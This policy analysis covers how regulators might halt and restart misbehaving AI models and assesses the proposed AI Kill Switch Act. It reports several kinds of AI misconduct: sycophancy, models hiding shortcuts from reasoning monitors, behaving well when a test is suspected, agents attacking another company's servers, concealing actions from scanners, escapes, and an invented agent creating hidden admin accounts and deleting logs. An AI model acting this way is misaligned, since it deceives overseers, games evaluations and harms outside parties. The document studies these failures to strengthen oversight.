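OpenAI came closer to finding a cause in training after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the effect. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

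OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

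This is a root cause in OSHA's sense, since it points to something the developer can correct. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment to confirm it. The obvious test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs-up reward and see whether the sycophancy went away. OpenAI could at least name possible causes within a week because it had a good earlier version and a short list of changes since then, but no such list would exist for an entirely new model.

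OpenAI could end the danger without the explanation by going back to a version whose behaviour it knew. Rolling back is the quickest safe way to restart when a good version exists. It does not help if every earlier version has the same fault, or if users cannot do without the new version's abilities.

The case also shows that pre-release tests can miss a fault. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A regulator relying on the same evaluations to approve a restart would have approved the faulty update.

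### Repairs that hide the fault

A developer can make a symptom rarer without making the model safer. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which it penalised a model for taking shortcuts, but mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

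An examiner who reads only a model's reasoning could be badly misled about whether a repair worked. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a test and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. After the repair, it still takes 100 but mentions only 35. The examiner would see a 61 percent fall in shortcuts, even though the model takes them as often as before and the developer has lost most of its ability to notice them.

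A penalty discourages whatever triggers it, so a model penalised for what it writes can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about fewer of them. Training does not distinguish between the two. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A fall in the rate of symptoms therefore cannot by itself justify restarting the deployment. It is better evidence if the examiner measures the fault in a way that the repair could not have influenced. If the fault is taking shortcuts, the examiner could compare the finished work with the instructions without looking at the model's reasoning.

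The same problem can arise without any penalty if a developer tries one repair after another on the same test. Suppose the fault appears in 2 percent of runs and the test has 100 runs. A repair that does nothing has a 13 percent chance of passing. If the developer tries ten such repairs, the chance that at least one passes is 76 percent. The examiner can prevent this by holding back some scenarios, using them once on the final version, and replacing them if the model fails.

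Ideally, an examiner would look inside the model to confirm that the fault has gone. Interpretability researchers try to do this by working out what a model's internal activity represents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms and now focuses on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success at translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The tools could reveal a fault that other tests had missed, but a regulator should not approve a restart just because they found nothing.

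### How much a clean test proves

An examiner who cannot inspect the fault directly has to run the repaired model many times and count the failures. Even a test with no failures leaves some doubt, but how much is easy to calculate.

Suppose the model fails on a proportion *p* of tasks, and the examiner gives it *n* independent tasks. It passes each task with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the examiner rules out any failure rate at which the model would pass every task less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the highest rate left is about 3/*n*.

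After 3,000 trials without a failure, the examiner can be 95 percent confident that the model fails on no more than one task in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles ten million tasks a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. With 300,000 clean trials, the limit falls to one in 100,000, or 100 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million clean trials, as many tasks as the model handles in three days.

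| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day at ten million tasks | The same, if only 4 percent of trials are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 25 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. A test is still useful if the model fails once. One failure in 300,000 trials would raise the limit from 100 to about 158 failures a day. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on what a failure does. Either would be a nuisance if the failures were flattering answers, but intolerable if they were attacks on other companies' servers.

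### Why the real limit is higher

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

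A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. But if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, only the remaining 4 percent of trials would be informative. A test with 300,000 trials would then be no more informative than one with 12,000, and the limit would rise from 100 to 2,500 failures a day. The limit may be higher still, because the situations a model fails to recognise as tests may be simpler than the ones in which it would misbehave.

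In the Mythos 5 replays, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models have improved because of better training or because they recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think recognising tests may be part of the explanation, since Opus 5.5 more often wrote that it might be in an alignment test. A regulator deciding whether to allow a restart would face the same disagreement, and more runs of the same test would not resolve it.

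A model may also refuse a task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research by four frontier models and found no confirmed case, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with the research. A refusal is neither sabotage nor evidence that the model would have done the work honestly, so an examiner should leave refusals out of *n*.

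People also change how they use a model. The limit of 3/*n* applies only to the mixture of tasks in the test. If customers started using the model to run their payment systems, and this grew to 1 percent of its work, the test would not cover 100,000 of its tasks a day. A regulator could deal with this by approving the restart only for the uses the examiner had tested.

Trials are not always independent, either. Three thousand versions of almost the same question may provide little more evidence than one. Conversely, agents may influence each other in use but not in the test. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on their main message board joined in, many soon after others had shown that the attack was possible. Thousands of clean runs by isolated agents would not have ruled out behaviour spreading in this way. If a developer intends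 to run agents in groups, the examiner should test whole groups and count each group as one trial.

Finally, the limit holds only if the examiner's monitor catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The examiner can estimate the share missed by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the monitor catches. This check seems worth making, because METR's AI system failed to detect some of the faked commands.

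### Restart evidence that exists now

A regulator can already ask a developer to reproduce the fault. The developer can do this with replays like the institute's if it has kept the model and the records of what led to the failure. Some faults will not recur on demand, and the regulator should then be more suspicious of any claim to have repaired them, because it has nothing to compare the repaired model with.

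The regulator can also require the repaired model to pass scenarios that the developer has not seen. These should include variations on the original fault, as well as ordinary tasks to show whether the repair has made the model refuse reasonable requests. A few hundred scenarios are enough to expose a repair that works only on the original case, but far too few to show that a failure is rare.

Limited use under supervision can provide a larger number of trials. Suppose the model passes 3,000 tests and the regulator then allows it 10,000 real tasks a day, with a monitor that checks risky actions before they take effect. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, about ten failures would occur on the first day, and the regulator would soon know the repair had not worked. Thirty days without a failure would provide 300,000 trials on real work, which the model is less likely to mistake for a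 test. Developers can analyse records on this scale, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts showed.

The main objection is that a deceptive model could behave well until supervision ended. The regulator can make this harder by keeping the same monitoring in place as use expands, so that there is no obvious change to trigger different behaviour. The regulator should also choose early users whose work resembles that of later ones, because otherwise the 300,000 trials will test the wrong tasks.

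No developer can yet fully explain why a model misbehaved, or prove that a fix has removed the tendency and not just its visible signs. A rule for resuming deployment could instead require the developer to test its leading explanation, for instance by retraining a smaller model without the suspected cause, and to report the result even if it is inconclusive.

Testing cannot rule out a failure that would be disastrous if it happened even once. A model that completed ten million tasks without failing could still fail three times in the next ten million. For such dangers, the regulator has to rely on limiting what the model can reach, as the FAA relied on the 787's battery enclosure.

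## Proposed AI halting laws and a worked example of an order

No American statute lets an agency stop an AI model because the model misbehaved. The bill that comes closest is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

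### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sets two main tests. Building the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer such technology to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that only publishes weights for download would probably not meet the hosting requirement. Rep. Ted Lieu has confirmed that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

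Because the revenue test looks at the previous year, a start-up that released its first model in March 2027 could not come under the Act until January 2028, whatever the model did before then. Established developers could argue, less convincingly, that the Act also excludes a model as new as Claude Fable 5, which Commerce restricted three days after its release, because it had earned nothing in the previous year. The better reading is that revenue from older models brings a company's new ones under the Act too, because the bill's phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" suggests that a company may have several. CISA could settle the question when it updates both definitions by rule, as the bill requires.

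Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

### Four kinds of incident

A covered incident can take four forms. A model may sabotage or interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down. It may take an action that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It may conceal a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Or it may pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by removing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights.

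Unintended conduct qualifies only if it causes deaths or damage, but the other categories have no minimum severity. The government could therefore stop a model that was hiding its actions from its overseers even if no one had been hurt yet, which the mine and DEA tests probably would not allow. But a coding agent that deleted one line from a log, in one session out of a million, would also qualify because it concealed an action. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would arguably qualify too, for pursuing a goal that OpenAI did not intend.

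The bill separates such cases from serious ones only through the word "proportionate". If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, he or she may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That standard does not include the harm an order could cause users. The bill requires CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but does not require the Secretary to consider it before issuing an order.

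The Secretary also cannot act until an incident occurs, even if laboratory tests have already shown signs of danger. The bill uses the phrase "evidence of a credible risk" only to describe the graduated measures that CISA should consider making companies able to take.

### Appeals and penalties

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of its activity), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The government must then verify compliance by audit or inspection. Few existing AI rules require a company to preserve anything, so the bill's preservation requirement is an improvement, although it doesn't cover training data or code.

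The company can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days. It also has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A model could therefore be offline for a week before its developer received a refusal, without reasons, from the official who issued the order. The Supreme Court accepted a five-day wait in the surface-mining case, but that statute gave inspectors specific criteria. A law that combined loose criteria with refusal by silence would be harder to defend.

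Fines would run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the higher fine would be ruinous. If a model earned $20 billion a year, or $55 million a day, its developer could pay the fine and keep most of the revenue. For such a company, the attorney general's power to sue is the greater threat, because a judge could hold it in contempt.

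A clause near the end of the bill could undermine its main purpose. It excuses a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for a faulty report, but an off switch that doesn't work is also a technical defect. If a switch failed under the Act, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September 2026, the developer could argue that it owed nothing if it repaired the switch within those 30 days. Congress should exclude the shutdown capability from this clause.

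### What the text leaves out

The bill does not specify how much evidence the Secretary needs to "determine" that an incident occurred. A court would presumably apply the general rule that agencies may not act arbitrarily, which gives the Secretary wide discretion. If a model's developer said a deleted log entry was a bug and the government called it concealment, neither would know in advance how sure the Secretary had to be.

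An order also has no expiry date, and the bill does not require anyone to find out why the incident happened. The audit covers only whether the company obeyed the order. The Secretary may investigate and demand documents, but the bill sets no remediation milestones for the company and no restart criteria. A developer that repaired its model in the third week would have missed the 48-hour deadline for the only internal appeal the bill provides, and would have no set procedure for asking the Secretary to lift the order. Federal rail law avoids this problem by requiring every emergency order to include standards for obtaining relief.

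### Whether it would have reached the Hugging Face attack

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 shutdown as problems the bill addresses. But the drafters are very unlikely to have had the attack in mind when they wrote it. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

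The bill may not cover the attack, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that OpenAI described the attack as having occurred during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and one of the models was unreleased. This reason seems weaker, because the bill requires the company to offer covered technology to others, which OpenAI does, but its definition of that technology mentions only computing power.

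The government could reasonably argue that the testing exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment" and agents breaking into another company's servers have left that environment. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or require to be controlled. A judge could rule either way. A short amendment would remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a model acts on a person or computer outside the test.

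The bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a way around its safeguards during testing, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or hurt anyone. The clearest fit among the 2026 cases is OpenAI's long-running model, which hid its actions from a security scanner while working for OpenAI staff. It did much less damage than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

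### The bill's prospects

As of 30 November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unpassed bills expire. If it fails, he will be well placed to reintroduce it, because House Democrats, who will control the House from January, elected him caucus chair on 18 November.

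The larger dispute is over state law. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed keeping more protective state laws. Lieu would reject federal rules that prevented states from going further. California is already going further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package introduced on 7 December that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving systems.

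### Powers to block training and limit capability

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the broadest government power. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general pacing of the most advanced models. He opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

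Under Amodei's outline, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This would fill the two main gaps in the Kill Switch Act, because officials could act before an incident and stop a dangerous test. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgements. But the outline does not define that process, and "unacceptable risk" is no clearer than "proportionate".

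Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He supports the power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because so little is known about measuring these risks. He mainly objects that the plan would not slow development enough. Under the speed limit, a much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. Lifland's modelling suggests this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

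A waiting period helps guard against misaligned behaviour by giving faults time to appear before the model starts shaping the next one. It also applies automatically, so the government does not have to prove anything. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period and has delayed one training run by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Two weeks is probably too short to expose such faults, since OpenAI's second escape came about six weeks after its first pause ended.

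OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the Axios column, explains that laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

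The plan puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the FAA did with the 787. But it is triggered by a model's capabilities rather than its past actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, so a capability limit would have to be very low to prevent a similar attack. The plan is better seen as an addition to a halting power than as a substitute for one.

Academic work has also concentrated on wider halts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out measures that would let governments stop dangerous development everywhere at once, such as tracking advanced chips. An order against one hosted model does not need these measures, because the developer can switch the model off. They would become necessary if someone stole the weights and ran them elsewhere.

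### Rules for the next Fable 5

Other proposals respond to how the Fable 5 halt was handled. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to block or deter deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, while avoiding "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". After the halt, Anthropic called for regulations that apply equally to all leading developers, and for a "durable, transparent process".

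Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale rates how far a technique takes a user beyond existing tools (capability), how many different harmful tasks it works for (breadth), how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the technique in that report would score low for capability and breadth. With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government would have had specific criteria to argue about in June.

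The draft scale has no score at which a halt becomes justified, so the government still could not have used it to decide when to act. The companies writing it are also those it would be used against. It does not suit misaligned behaviour either, because that doesn't require anyone to discover a technique or turn it into a weapon. A comparable scale for misbehaving agents might rate how much harm the action could do, how many kinds of task it appears in, whether the model persists after an instruction to stop, and whether ordinary monitoring catches it. The Mythos 5 replays suggest that persistence should carry a lot of weight.

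Maldonado's procedure is the most detailed. Before restricting a hosted model, the government would give its developer written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, set deadlines and a way to appeal. Officials would start with narrow restrictions and escalate only if the fix failed. She also wants a public rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities, and protection for academic and small-company research. For misaligned behaviour, officials should instead impose the narrow restriction first, then give the developer time to fix the problem.

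A halting procedure also depends on the capacity of the agency that runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which Commerce Department testers at CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. Under the framework, developers may proceed if CAISI misses its deadline, so a short-staffed agency would in effect approve models it had not finished evaluating. The institute adds that, with only about five leading laboratories, government examiners might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

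### The case against these powers

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, to a system of official approval.

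The capture argument is strongest against mandatory testing and evaluators, because the costs would weigh most on small companies. It is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, which exempts any company earning less than $500 million from its models. A halting power could still help incumbents, because they could report a competitor's faults in the hope of getting its model taken down.

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without letting any official choose which models may run. But it works slowly, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Amodei wants both liability and official power over which models may run. Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability alone is not enough. The dispute over California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports this view, since the company could keep operating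 while the state argued over documents.

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, objects more directly that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the Secretary must first find that an incident occurred. But the Act sets no minimum severity for concealment and no standard of evidence, so weak evidence of minor concealment could be enough.

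### An illustrative order

The following order is an illustration based on an invented case. Larch is a hosted agent that maintains customers' computer systems in two million sessions a day. Two customers report that it has created administrator accounts nobody asked for and deleted the log entries recording them. Government examiners check a random sample of 50,000 sessions against the customers' own server logs and find five more cases. That suggests about 200 cases a day, although with so few found, the true figure could be from about 65 to 470. Nobody has misused the accounts yet.

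| Term | What the order requires | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Reliable evidence of unauthorised actions and possible serious harm for the first 30 days, then proof that both are more likely than not | Nuclear orders, then civil trials |
| First scope | Larch and its derivatives may not create accounts, change permissions or edit logs, and the developer may not add customers | Device stop orders, the Philips decree |
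| Fallback | Hospitals and utilities have 72 hours to move this work to staff or a tested older model, with human approval of each action until then | Phenformin |
| Evidence | The developer preserves weights, earlier versions, training records and logs | The Kill Switch Act, extended |
| Hearing | Challenge within two days, a ruling by an outside panel within five more, and a full hearing by day 30 | FAA emergency appeals |
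| Independent expert | The regulator chooses, the developer pays, and the expert has no ties to the developer | Philips's revenue auditor |
| Root-cause report | By day 21, a report that links each problem to a cause and each cause to an action | Peach Bottom |
| Tests | Replays of known cases, 400 variants the developer has not seen, and a surprise test of the off switch | The UK institute's Mythos 5 replays |
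| Restart | 1 percent of sessions, then 10 percent, then all, with a power to stop again by letter | Peach Bottom, Abbott |
| Expiry | Day 30, unless the panel renews the order for up to 60 days, after which only a court can extend it | Food detention |
| No cause found | A tested barrier, an older version or a court order | The 787, the Mine Act |

The regulator can act on evidence this thin because the order is narrow. Suppose that losing these functions costs customers $3 million a day, or $90 million over 30 days, and that criminals using the hidden accounts would do $2 billion of damage in that time. The order is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 4.5 percent. Turning Larch off completely would cost $40 million a day, or $1.2 billion over 30 days, so the chance would have to exceed 60 percent. The examiners have good evidence of what Larch did but little idea whether anyone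 will exploit the accounts, so they could defend the narrow order but probably not a complete shutdown.

The order also applies inside the company, because Larch could create hidden accounts on the developer's own systems. The examiners should replay the known cases on the older model before anyone relies on it as a fallback.

The expert may run the stored weights in isolation. The root-cause report must include a test of the developer's leading explanation, but a plausible explanation is enough for a restart if the other conditions are met.

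Ordinary tasks would not show whether Larch had been repaired. If an unrepaired Larch failed once in 10,000 sessions, it would have a 96 percent chance of completing all 400 tests without a fault. The tests therefore have to begin just before the point where Larch misbehaved, with details changed.

In the first stage, the restored functions run in 20,000 sessions a day, and a monitor holds each risky action until someone approves it. An unrepaired model would attempt about two unauthorised actions a day. Fifteen days without one would give 300,000 clean sessions and, by the 3/*n* rule, an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100,000 sessions. That could still mean 20 failures a day at full volume. Another 15 clean days at 10 percent of sessions would lower that limit to about two failures a day at full volume. If all went well, Larch would be fully back by day 60, and the order would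 still need one renewal.

The panel should renew the order only if the regulator presents new evidence or shows that the developer has missed a milestone. Without this requirement, renewal would become routine and the expiry date would not limit how long the halt lasts.

If nobody has found a cause by day 90, the developer can either return to an older version that passes the same tests or keep Larch and add a safeguard that blocks the dangerous action. Here the safeguard is simple, because customers' systems can refuse to let any AI agent create an administrator account. Testers would try to defeat it before the restart, and an independent body would continue the investigation. If no safeguard worked and a failure could be catastrophic, the regulator would have to ask a court for a longer ban, on the ground that nobody knew how to make the model safe. A custodian would keep the weights in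 the meantime.

### A danger that moves faster than the order

In the invented case, checking the logs might take two days, during which Larch would create about 400 more accounts. The developer can find and delete those. If Larch had instead been copying its own weights to outside servers, two days would be far too long.

A law could address this by allowing an emergency stop before the full order. One duty officer could halt an entire model for 72 hours on one credible report, much as a mine inspector can clear a tunnel. The stop would lapse unless the regulator issued a full order, and officials could not repeat it on the same facts. The developer would also have a duty to halt the model before being told to, as a restaurant owner does with a restaurant.

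Faster orders would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI took about 11 days to notice what its agents were doing. The Kill Switch Act would then have allowed another 15 days for a report. A 24-hour reporting deadline and continuous monitoring would save more time than any change to the hearing schedule.

### An official who wants to punish a company

Suppose an administration is angry with a developer for refusing a military contract, and government engineers find that the developer's model once deleted a log entry. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could call this concealment and order a shutdown. The Secretary would decide the petition, could deny it by not responding, and would not have to publish the evidence. The D.C. Circuit would consider whether the action was proportionate and could intervene, but probably not in the first week.

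The illustrative order would make retaliation harder. Someone outside the government would have to confirm the conduct, and the regulator would publish its findings with only the sensitive details removed. The regulator would also have to run the same tests on competing models. If those models deleted log entries just as often, an order against one company would look like retaliation, and a judge would have the test results. The outside panel would rule within a week of the order, and its members should have fixed terms so that the administration could not replace them during a case.

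Some abuse would still be possible. A 72-hour stop just before a product launch or share sale could do lasting damage even if the panel cancelled it, and customers who had moved to a competitor might not return. Compensation, as in England's food law, would be a partial remedy. It should cover only orders that no reasonable official would have issued, because compensating for every false alarm could discourage honest officials from using the power.
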